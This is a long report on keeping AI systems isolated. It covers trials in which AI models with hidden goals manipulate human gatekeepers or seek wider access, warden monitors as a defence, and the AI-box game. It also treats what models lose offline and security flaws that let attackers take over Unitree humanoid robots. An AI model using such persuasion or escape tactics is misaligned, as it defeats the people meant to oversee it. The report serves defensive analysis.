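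When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* describes an earlier study of nearly 77,000 UK participants, published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, who also led that study, said that developers can train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as massive ones. Running only a small model on the isolated server therefore does not guarantee that the model's text is safe to read.

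In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a gatekeeper's job. Each of their 120 participants made four decisions after talking to an AI that wrote only two to four sentences at a time. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the four. For example, a coding assistant helping to build a simple website tried to get access to the user's entire home directory, far more than it needed. Without any protection, participants made the decision the AI wanted 65.4% of the time. The trial had no group that decided without an AI, so some of these may have been mistakes that people would have made anyway.

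The trial also bears on Babcock and colleagues' advice to withhold personal details about staff. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, raises the same concern about human guards. In one of the two manipulative conversations, Wachowiak and colleagues gave the AI each participant's personality scores and some facts about what they knew, but this did not significantly raise its success rate. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference, so the value of withholding such details is uncertain.

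### From donors to gatekeepers

A person deciding how to spend a £1 bonus has little reason to resist persuasion, whereas a gatekeeper may have a fixed rule, such as never connecting the system to a network, and could lose their job for breaking it. Someone can also come to sympathise with an argument and still refuse to act on it, so a 14-point shift on an opinion scale does not mean that 14% of gatekeepers would break the rule. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, which a gatekeeper would know. This difference may matter less than it seems, because earlier research they cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

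The trials probably overstate how easily a model could get someone to break a simple rule. But the system is useless if its gatekeeper refuses every request, so someone has to judge whether its research findings are sound, whether its code is safe to run and whether it has passed its safety tests. These judgments often rest mainly on the system's own text, and the trials show that such text can persuade people even when it is inaccurate.

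Technical expertise does not reliably protect readers either. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) examines Google engineer Blake Lemoine's conversations with the company's LaMDA language model. As the model produced more emotional language, including statements that it feared being turned off, Lemoine increasingly treated its words as evidence of inner states. This is a single case, and Lemoine was not guarding an isolated system, but he knew he was talking to a program.

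Gatekeepers also have to resist persuasion on every shift. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per shift of persuading its gatekeeper to let it out (an invented figure). With three shifts a day, it has about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once in a year. No trial has been nearly large enough to measure a failure rate that low among trained staff.

### Defences for the gatekeeper

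The best-tested defence is a second AI, which Wachowiak and colleagues call a warden, that reads the conversation and privately warns the person. The warden cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though it was the weaker model. In the home-directory case, the rate fell by 39 percentage points. These are large improvements, but a 30% failure rate would still be unacceptable for a gatekeeper.

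The warden also made people too suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, the share of good decisions fell by 8.6 percentage points. Some of this loss was mild, because people who refused a justified request for folder access usually offered something narrower, such as pasting in the text the AI needed.

Wachowiak and colleagues also simulated 14 scenarios with language models in the human role. In one, a sandboxed AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. Across all 14, a warden reduced the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. The simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real participants did, so these figures are weak evidence of how a real operator would behave.

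Restricting the output itself is another option, and the persuasion trials suggest which restrictions are worth having.

- **Short, slow messages.** Hackenburg and colleagues tested this directly, and it removed about 30% of the AI's effect. In return, each message took a minute and a half, and participants rated both the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100.
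- **Plain language.** A developer could make the system write in a dry, factual style. This costs little, but nobody in these trials tested it, and the results give reason to doubt it. The AI persuaded people mainly with facts, which a dry report would still contain.
- **Multiple-choice answers.** None of the trials tested these, so the case for them is still theoretical. They also cost the most, since the gatekeeper cannot even ask why the system chose a surprising answer.

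A developer can also change who reads the output and what they can do about it. Yudkowsky suggested trying his game with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who has no authority to release the AI, but left others to run those versions. A reader without the power to connect the system would have to convince a colleague who has it. The argument might weaken on the way, since the canvassers moved opinion only a little more than half as far as the AI did. That advantage disappears if the reader forwards the system's text or if the colleague already has an interest in connecting the system. The drawback is that the decision is slower and made by someone who knows less about the work.

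Rotating gatekeepers would make it harder for any of them to form a long relationship with a system, as Lemoine did. None of these trials tested rotation, and one conversation per person, with a median length of 14 minutes, was enough to change opinions. Rotation also exposes more people to the system, which may need to persuade only one of them. Each new gatekeeper has to learn the project, and wiping the system's memory at every handover would make the system repeat work too.

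A compulsory wait between deciding to widen a system's access and doing so might be more useful. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, said after some reflection that they no longer stood by the decision. Opinion changes also faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, which supports a wait, but they measured the fading after months, and a laboratory would want to wait days. The wait would barely disrupt ordinary use, because it would apply only to requests for more access and the system could keep answering questions in the meantime.

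## Measurements of what language models lose offline

Even when isolation holds, the model can't look anything up online. To measure how much this reduces performance, a tester has to run the same model on the same questions under three conditions: with no tools, with offline tools such as a code interpreter and a search engine for stored documents, and with the live web. The loss from isolation is the difference between the scores with offline tools and with the live web, because an isolated site can still use anything that runs on its own machines.

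AI developers often publish only two scores for a model, "no tools" and "with tools", and the tools usually include both a code interpreter and a web browser. The gap between these scores can overstate what the model loses offline, because an isolated model can still use a code interpreter. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions with no tools, 65 with offline tools and 70 with those tools and the web. Isolation lowers its score by 5 points, but the two published scores would differ by 20.

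### Scores with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model answered 56.8% correctly without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page that summarises the company's results. An isolated copy with its own code interpreter would probably lose less than this 7.9-point gap, because some of the gain came from features that need no network. The tools included code execution, and the model with tools could also work for much longer, up to 3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), by condensing its notes every 50,000 tokens.

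Web access can also inflate a score, since people discuss the exam's questions online. Anthropic blocked known sources of such discussion, had another model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model had copied it from such a source. Without these checks, a test would count copied answers as a benefit of web access.

LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists a larger gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). DeepSeek measured its score at 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. DeepSeek does not say what the tools were, so it is unclear how much of the 17.3-point gain an isolated copy would keep.

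Two research groups have tested the offline half of the comparison under more controlled conditions, by giving models a search engine over a fixed collection of documents and no web access. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted questions from four existing tests. HotpotQA has short factual questions that require combining facts from different documents, and Total Recall QA includes questions that require counting or otherwise calculating over many facts. DeepSearchQA questions often require a complete list, and BrowseComp-Plus questions concern obscure facts that take a long search to find. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used the full BrowseComp-Plus test to compare search software.

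The scores in each row of the table come from a single report. Differences between rows can reflect the test, the model or the setup.

| Test | Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | What the tools were | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | Live web and code | *Humanity’s Last Exam* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | Not specified | LLM Reference |
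| HotpotQA, 204 questions | GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.7% | 94.6% | 4.9 | Offline search | Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues |
| Total Recall QA, 68 questions | GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.8% | 94.1% | 7.3 | Offline search | Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues |
| DeepSearchQA, 71 questions | GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.4% | 90.1% | 19.7 | Offline search | Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 80 questions | GPT-6.1 Sol | 52.5% | 85.0% | 32.5 | Offline search | Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues |
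| BrowseComp-Plus, 830 questions | Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 4.6% | 80.1% | 75.5 | Offline search | Vuong and colleagues |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered nine in ten of the short factual questions correctly without search, so it would lose little on them offline. It depended on search much more when it had to assemble a list or find obscure information. None of these reports ran all three conditions on the same questions, so the exact loss from isolation is still unmeasured, though the fixed-collection tests can bound it.

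### Replacing the web with a local library

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find on the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds on it by adding a fixed library, so that search agents can be compared without changes to the web affecting the results.

Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to find web pages supporting every clue in each question. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for replacements where the evidence fell short. This left 830 questions. To make the search difficult, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google, and added the results to the library as decoys. The library has 100,195 documents, averaging about 6 useful documents and 76 decoys per question.

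The quality of the search engine made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with one that matches documents by meaning. The older GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% and 35.4% with the same two engines. But when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the documents containing the evidence, it scored 93.5%, which shows that it could understand the documents but mostly failed to find them.

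Vuong and colleagues worked on this weakness with software that searches long passages, shows the model only the most relevant snippet from each, and lets it retrieve the surrounding text. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 30-billion-weight Tongyi model scored 62.6% with a basic search and 80.1% with the full software. The model and the library were the same, so the 17.5-point gain came from better local software alone. An operator who uses a poor search engine to measure how much performance isolation takes away will overestimate the loss.

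However, these scores are a best case, because Chen and colleagues built the library to contain the answers. Vuong and colleagues also tried two larger, more general collections, each with its own questions. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, 51.3% on questions answerable from 6 million Wikipedia articles, and 68.4% on 57 questions answerable from ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that Nvidia assembled for training language models.

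The model did better with ClimbMix, the larger of the two general collections, than with Wikipedia. The question sets differ, which could explain the whole gap, but repetition probably helped too. The ClimbMix questions have an average of 117 relevant documents each and the Wikipedia questions fewer than two, and a fact that appears in more documents is easier to find. This suggests that a local library should keep overlapping sources, even though removing them would save space.

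Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also used ClimbMix, partly because Nvidia had assembled it without these questions in mind. Their search index for it is 559 gigabytes, small enough to fit on one ordinary drive that a technician could carry into an air-gapped site.

Across all four tests, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 334 of the 423 questions correctly with no tools and 389 with the local library, a gain of 55. A perfect live web search could have added at most 89 correct answers, the number of questions the model missed without tools, so on these questions the library provided at least about 62% of the gain possible from the web.

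Gaps in the library did not cause most of the remaining errors. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues switched off all tools and gave the model the supporting documents for the 34 questions it had missed, it answered 32 correctly. Some of the original errors may have been mistakes in reasoning about documents the model had already found, which a larger library would not have fixed either.

The 62% figure covers only questions whose evidence Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues could verify in ClimbMix, so it measures how well a model finds answers that are in the library and doesn't measure how often the library contains them. Only 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus passed their checks. The library could probably answer more than those 80, because they also rejected questions for ambiguous answers and their search tool may have missed evidence that was present. Still, an operator can't assume that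 half a billion general documents will cover an unusual subject.

An offline library should cover more of what a system needs when the system has a narrow job. If a hospital wants an isolated model to help interpret test results, its staff can list the journals and guidelines they use and copy them in. That library would be closer to the purpose-built BrowseComp-Plus collection than to ClimbMix. OpenAI's offline world applies the same idea to training.

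### Knowledge that goes out of date

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives May 2026 as the model's training cutoff, the date of its most recent training data. The model's built-in knowledge was therefore about two months old at release, and would be about 14 months old at a site that installed the model that day and kept it for a year.

An isolated model cannot check the web to see whether a fact has changed, and its tone may not show that an answer could be out of date. If asked who runs a company, it may confidently name last year's chief executive. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

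A local library also goes out of date. The Wikipedia collection that Vuong and colleagues used dates from November 2023. Its age hardly mattered in their test because the questions have fixed answers, but the collection would be a poor source on AI companies or tax rates. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that even some supposedly stable questions in the original tests had official answers that were no longer correct.

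Updating the library takes much less work than replacing the model, because text takes up little space and the model needs no retraining. Most of that work is checking each delivery for planted instructions. A data diode could bring in new documents every day without opening a path out, so a site mainly worried about leaks could still keep its library current.

Programming tools change quickly, but on an air-gapped site they change only when someone brings in an update. This makes a model's out-of-date knowledge less of a problem for programming there. A model that knows last year's version of a software package may be a good match for a server that still runs it.

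### Smaller models on local hardware

A site with one or two servers may be unable to run a frontier model. Its operator can choose a model with fewer weights or compress a larger one by storing each weight less precisely. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 30.5 billion weights needs about 61 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits, it needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card. This rounding can reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on the model and method, so the operator should test the compressed version on the site's own tasks.

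In the ClimbMix tests, Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, answered 139 of the 423 questions with no tools and 228 with the library. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 334 with no tools. Switching to the smaller model therefore lowered the score on these questions more than taking away the larger model's library did.

The library helped small models most on simple questions. Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion weights, rose from 27.5% to 70.1% on HotpotQA, surpassing Gemma's score. On BrowseComp-Plus, it rose only from 5.0% to 16.3%. A library can supply facts that a small model never learned, but the model still has to plan a long search and recognise the answer. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues caution that their comparison can't separate search skill from reasoning or prior knowledge, and they ran each model only once.

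Vuong and colleagues found a similar pattern with better search software. A 27-billion-weight Qwen model scored 87.1% on the purpose-built library, about 8 points below GPT-5.4, and 35.1% on the ClimbMix questions, about 33 points below. The second gap is imprecise because there were only 57 questions, but it is too large to be mostly chance. A small model seems reasonable for a well-defined job with a carefully stocked library, but poorly suited to open-ended research.

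### When only an open-weight model is available

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and offer access over the internet, which an air-gapped site does not have. A few developers will install a closed model on a customer's isolated network, mainly for governments. Other air-gapped sites have to use an open-weight model.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best score on the index has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. Four months is a third of a year, so the lag should be worth about 5 points:

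14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points, and 15 × 4/12 = 5 points.

Epoch AI also measured the gap directly and got 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The calculation gives a lower figure because it assumes smooth progress, while the best score rises in jumps.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi was at least five months behind. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Of the nearly 8 points between Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro, about 6 came from progress during those five months, in line with the trend, and the other 2 are the gap between Kimi and Gemini. All of these scores are uncertain by several points.

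The four-month estimate is roughly how long an isolated site must wait for an open-weight model as good as today's best closed one, and the eight-point estimate is how much worse its model is in the meantime. At the current pace, the frontier takes six to seven months to gain eight points. The eight-point estimate is the right one for measuring lost capability.

Other comparisons mostly suggest that four months is optimistic.

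- **Over time.** Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly since that measurement, in October 2025. The newsletter Interconnects puts the lag on the same index at three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.
- **By subject.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.
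- **On private tests.** *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are harder to game. But some companies that host open-weight models run them badly, which could make the private gap look too large.
- **On another index.** *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model scoring 51, had matched a closed model released only 3.4 months before it. The best closed model by then scored 60.

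Interconnects also points out that standard tests run every model in the same simple setup, but developers train their models to work inside particular agent software. An isolated site should therefore check that it can run both the weights and the matching software offline.

The delay also grows after installation. If a site starts 8 points behind with the best open-weight model and keeps that model for a year, it will end the year about 22 points behind, assuming the frontier keeps advancing at the same pace. Replacing the model every three months would limit the gap to about 12 points. For most sites, the replacement schedule will matter more than whether open-weight developers catch up by another month or two. But frequent replacement makes more work for staff, who have to carry in and test each new model.

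### Which tasks lose the most

Language models lose very little when they analyze documents offline, because a model that already has the relevant contracts or medical records doesn't need to search for them. Tests in which researchers supplied the evidence directly came close to this situation, and GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% on them without web access.

A model should also lose little in mathematics, since a problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, and code interpreters and proof checkers run locally. The model would miss recent papers, which matters more to a research mathematician than to an engineer checking a calculation. It should also lose little in programming if the site keeps local copies of the software packages and manuals its projects use. Programming offline becomes harder when a project needs a new package or when the cause of a bug is explained only in a recent online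 discussion. These judgments are based on what the tasks require, because the paired scores above don't separate out mathematics or programming.

Offline models lose nearly all their ability to do tasks that depend on current facts. Even a more capable model cannot work out this morning's exchange rate, and a local library contains it only if someone delivered it this morning. An isolated model can draft an order or choose a flight, but it cannot pay for either. It also cannot repair a customer's website or update a supplier's database, because it has no connection to those systems.

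A person can still do some of this work by hand. If the model writes a list of changes for a customer's website, an employee can check them and enter the ones they approve from a connected computer, though this is slower. For an agent that makes hundreds of small changes a day, relying on an employee in this way would remove most of the reason for using it.

The published tests leave out most of these badly affected tasks. Testers prefer questions with stable answers because they would otherwise have to keep correcting the answer key, and a fixed collection cannot test a purchase or a repair. Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that their collections miss the changing nature of the web. A company that reads "the library recovered at least 62%" as a forecast for its own work could expect far too much if half of that work is booking, buying and checking what happened today. It would do better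 to take a month of real tasks, separate out those that need live information or access to someone else's system, and test the rest offline.

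## Humanoid robots without a network

A disconnected language model can work out what to do but usually needs a person to do it. A humanoid robot can do the work itself, so it may remain both useful and dangerous without a network. Its usefulness offline depends mainly on how much of its control software fits on its onboard computer.

### Fast control and slow planning

Many recent robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Interpreting the instruction can be much slower than controlling the movements. The robot can pause to work out that "clear the table" means starting with the glasses, which takes a lot of knowledge. If a glass starts to slip, the fingers have to react at once, though this takes little knowledge.

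*Helix*, a technical description from the Californian robot maker Figure, explains how the company divided these jobs. A planning model with 7 billion weights processes the camera image and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second and condenses the relevant information into a list of numbers. A movement controller with 80 million weights takes that list and the newest image, then sets targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Each model runs on its own processor inside the robot. The controller uses the latest list in memory, so it never waits for the planner.

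At 200 steps a second, each step lasts 5 milliseconds. Suppose the controller ran on a distant server instead, and each image took 100 milliseconds (an invented figure) to reach the server and come back as a command. The robot would go through 20 steps before the command arrived, and a hand moving at one metre per second would travel 10 centimetres, far enough to miss a glass or knock it over. Balance is even more sensitive to delay. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor with a third model that adjusts the robot's balance 1,000 times a second, so the same delay would last 100 steps.

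Fast control therefore has to run on board, but planning can happen elsewhere. Figure's planner produces a new list every 110 to 140 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond trip to a server would make each list nearly twice as old, but a plan such as "pick up the bowl" is usually still right a tenth of a second later.

Google DeepMind used a similar division in a robot model it introduced in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a large model in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot's own computer, which turns the large model's output into movements. The movements come in short batches so that the robot can keep moving while it waits for the next batch, but the last movements in each batch rely on an older view of the scene. Without a connection, the robot loses the model that interprets the scene and the instruction, so it needs a different model to work offline.

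### On-board models compared with larger ones

In 2025 Google DeepMind released a version of its model that runs entirely on the robot, and tested it against the larger one. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, reports roughly these success rates:

| Test | Larger model | On-board model | Best earlier on-board model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with unfamiliar scenes, instructions and movements (9 tasks) | 60–75% | 52–74% | 11–36% |
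| Learning a new task from fewer than 100 examples (7 tasks) | 80% | 68% | 53% |

The ranges in the first row cover three kinds of unfamiliarity. On newly learned tasks, the on-board model succeeded 12 percentage points less often than the larger model. A robot that attempted such a task 100 times a day would fail about 32 times instead of 20. The larger model also followed both easy and hard instructions better.

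These figures measure what is lost by using a smaller model, but a robot without internet access does not always need one. A factory could run a large model on a server in its own building and connect the robot to it over a closed local network with a short round-trip time. The factory would need the large model's weights, though, which the developer may not provide. If the connection is wireless, the robot would also still need a radio.

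Google DeepMind released a second on-board model in July 2026. According to its *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model learns to control unfamiliar robots much faster than the first version. With the most training data, its success rate was 53.3% on a robot called SO101, compared with 6.7% for the first version, and 75.6% on another called Dexmate, compared with 33.3%. With the least data, the new model reached only 6.7% and 24.4%, so an owner still has to collect hours of examples for each task.

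Google DeepMind compared its new on-board model with the previous one but published no matching scores for its larger model, so the size of the gap between the on-board and larger models in 2026 is unclear. The company considers the on-board model competitive with larger ones on tasks like those in its training, but lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as weaknesses. Both matter for humanoids, which have many joints and appeal mostly because they could handle unfamiliar tasks. Developers evaluated the on-board model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and controlling a whole moving body is outside its scope. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the larger model doing this by walking a humanoid to a table, picking up a watering can and placing it in a bin on a low shelf.

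Figure's robots show that an on-board model can control a whole humanoid. In a company video, Helix 02 unloads and reloads a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen, a four-minute task with 61 actions and no human help. But Figure gives no success rate for the task, and a single good run is weak evidence of reliability. If each action worked 99% of the time and the robot could not recover from a mistake, it would finish all 61 only 54% of the time (0.99⁶¹ ≈ 0.54). Figure says the robot recovers from errors but doesn't say how often. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI demonstrates Helix-02 humanoid robots on 8-hour shifts* relays a stronger claim, also from the company, that a team of the robots can work a full shift autonomously.

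Smaller models are improving too. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a model that produces movements 32 times a second and needs less than one gigabyte of graphics memory. In simulation, it succeeded in 97.6% of 2,000 trials on a standard set of 40 tasks and averaged 88% on a second set of 50 tasks. The speed was measured on a powerful desktop graphics card, and simulated objects are easier to handle than real ones, so a battery-powered robot would probably do worse. Still, memory should no longer be the obstacle to running a simple manipulation model on board.

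A robot that repeats a few well-practised tasks therefore probably loses little capability by staying offline. A robot loses more on long or unfamiliar jobs, much as small language models with a local library did well on simple questions and badly on long searches.

### Other losses from disconnection

A robot's network link carries movement data and lets a remote operator take control when the robot gets stuck. Without the link, someone has to walk over to the robot, which is a minor nuisance in a staffed warehouse but a serious problem in the home of a person who cannot get up. An offline robot also can't look up the manual for an unfamiliar appliance unless someone has already stored it on board.

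Robots can also learn from each other through the network. One robot's failure with a new kind of door handle can become training data for every other robot of that model. Figure runs its models on board, but Sacra's investment research note *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer* reports that the company still updates its deployed robots wirelessly and improves their control with data from a BMW factory and from homes. An isolated site could send recordings out on a drive instead, but they would show the inside of the building, which a secure site may not want to share.

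Disconnecting a robot can also remove a safety check. Google DeepMind advises pairing its on-board model with a separate reasoning model that judges whether an action is sensible. Its newest reasoning model plans tasks lasting several minutes, detects people nearby and can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Parada lists it as available through Google's online services. An isolated site that cannot get a local copy must find another way to do these checks or go without them.

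The maker also can no longer remotely monitor the robot for faults, repair its software or disable it if it is stolen. Theft is more serious when the model runs on board, because the weights are stored in the robot instead of only in a data centre, and a thief gets the drive that holds them. A planner with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

### Security audits of the Unitree G1

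The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that costs about $20,000, has received the closest public scrutiny. The robot security company Alias Robotics took one apart, copied its files, studied its encryption and recorded its network traffic. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) gives the full account, and *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) gives a shorter one that includes work by two independent researchers. Alias Robotics develops security software for robots, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

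On 9 September 2025 the company recorded ten minutes of what the G1 sent to outside servers. Every five minutes the robot sent 4.5 to 4.6 kilobytes without notifying its user. These messages contained the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature of every joint, a list of running services, and how busy the computer was. At that rate the robot would send about 1.3 megabytes a day, less than the size of one photo from many phones. The data could reveal when the robot is working and roughly how it moves, but there is far too little of it for video.

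The amount of data that left the robot is less certain than these figures suggest. The messages alone would average about 120 bits per second, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also give a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection during the recording, which is more than 8,000 times as high. They do not explain the difference. The higher figure may be the speed during brief bursts, or the connection may have carried other data.

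In the shorter account, the researchers saw audio, video and laser scans of the surroundings moving between programs on the robot's local network, but could not confirm that any of this data reached the outside servers. The summary of the full report lists audio, visual and spatial data among what the robot transmits. The shorter account is more careful and is the better guide here. Unitree said in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that it collects no private or sensitive data without the user's authorization.

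The G1 reconnected to the outside servers within seconds of an interruption, so an owner who wants to isolate it should block the traffic with separate network equipment rather than rely on the robot's settings. The internal sensor streams were also unencrypted, so another device on the same local network could pick them up, even on private Wi-Fi.

Alias Robotics also installed an AI agent for security testing on the G1's processor. The agent mapped Unitree's cloud services and prepared attacks on them, which the researchers did not carry out. They argue that a robot could serve as a base for attacks inside an air-gapped building. This is plausible, but the test used a connected robot and an internet target. The researchers also do not say whether the agent's language model ran on the robot. If it ran in a data centre, the agent would not work in a building without internet access.

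### Taking control over Bluetooth

An attacker can do more harm by controlling a robot than by reading its data. In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw gave anyone within Bluetooth range full control of the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2. The researchers warned that an infected robot could take over others nearby without human help. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

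The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, according to *CVE-2025-35027*, the public record of the flaw. They told IEEE Spectrum that the company stopped answering in July, and they published their findings on 20 September while the flaw was still present. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

A year later another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, spent about three months on the G1 and found two ways to take complete control, one from the local network and one that, like the earlier attack, starts within Bluetooth range. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that an attacker could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones, alter its AI models and disable its collision detection. Laflamme could also force the robot to join a wireless network of his choosing, so an owner who never connects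 a G1 to the internet can't be sure it will stay disconnected.

One demonstration showed that a compromised robot could attack another, but it involved only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread through a warehouse.

Unitree handled this report better. By 6 August 2026 it had corrected a faulty ownership check on its cloud servers and paid Laflamme $5,000. The cloud repair protected every owner at once, but the remaining flaws are in software on each robot. When Laflamme published in late August, The Hacker News could not identify any software release that fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Once a fix exists, someone will have to bring it to each isolated robot in person.

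A conference programme from CCC, the German hackers' association, describes a talk by Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, who found flaws in Unitree's Bluetooth, long-range radio, video and cloud connections. They also manipulated the robot's AI agent through the instructions it received, which requires no flaw in the network software.

So far these are demonstrations by researchers. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a review of 89 studies that found no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. Researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, so the lack of similar findings about other makers is not evidence that their robots are safer. Alias Robotics rated the security of Unitree's G1 well above the industry average.

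### Government restrictions

The US government has responded by restricting where robots come from. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in July 2026 to bar the military from using Chinese robots. On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorizes communications equipment for sale, added foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots to its list of unacceptable national security risks. The listing bars new models, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The listing does not cover industrial arms, stationary robots or robots under 4.4 pounds, according to Humanoid Guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models*.

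Liu (2026), in *China’s humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*, reports that the FCC acted on a warning from a group of government agencies that hostile actors could use the robots' data for surveillance or "to remotely commandeer the robots". China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. The economic stakes are high because Chinese companies made 90% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025.

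The ban does little about robots already in use, such as the G1s in American laboratories. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) notes that the FCC could still revoke earlier authorizations and will probably exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Authorized robots may receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Those updates can fix known flaws, but they also keep open the connection that worried the agencies, through which a maker could install any other software. Isolation would address that worry more directly than a ban on new imports. A site could download each update on a separate computer, test it on one robot and carry it to the others by hand. This would prevent remote control, but staff would struggle to find a function hidden in an update.

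### What an offline robot can still do

Suppose a hospital buys a humanoid robot with an on-board model and removes every radio. A remote attacker can no longer reach the robot, and it can no longer send recordings to its maker. But it still has hands, a voice and a body that weighs as much as a child or an adult.

A humanoid robot can operate other machines with its hands. Figure's robot starts a dishwasher, takes a single pill from an organizer and pushes exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. In a hospital, a robot with the same skills could give a patient the wrong pill or press the wrong button on a ventilator, whether because of an attacker, a hidden goal or a mistake. A humanoid that could plug in a network cable could also undo an air gap. None of Figure's demonstrations involved this, but it probably requires similar finger control.

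The G1 also has 32 gigabytes of built-in storage, so a robot that works in an air-gapped room and charges in a connected one could carry data between them like a removable drive. To prevent this, the site would have to keep the robot inside permanently or wipe its storage at the door, which would also erase what it had learned about the room.

A robot that talks can persuade people. In the trials described earlier, AI models kept most of their persuasive effect even when limited to short messages, and a spoken reply can easily be as long as those messages. Patients and visitors who talk to a hospital robot, unlike the gatekeeper of a boxed language model, have not been warned that it may try to manipulate them. Google DeepMind's on-board model avoids most of this problem because it produces only movements. But the robot then can't ask what an unclear instruction meant or warn someone to step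 back, unless the developer adds a few fixed phrases.

Finally, people and objects around the robot can mislead it. Mayoral-Vilches lists studies in which researchers fed false signals to laser scanners, blinded cameras and used sound to disturb motion sensors. These attacks all work without a network. A person could also give the robot a false instruction, aloud or on a sign. A robot is therefore harder to isolate than an offline language model, because staff can check every document before they carry it to an isolated server but cannot check in advance everything a robot will see and hear.

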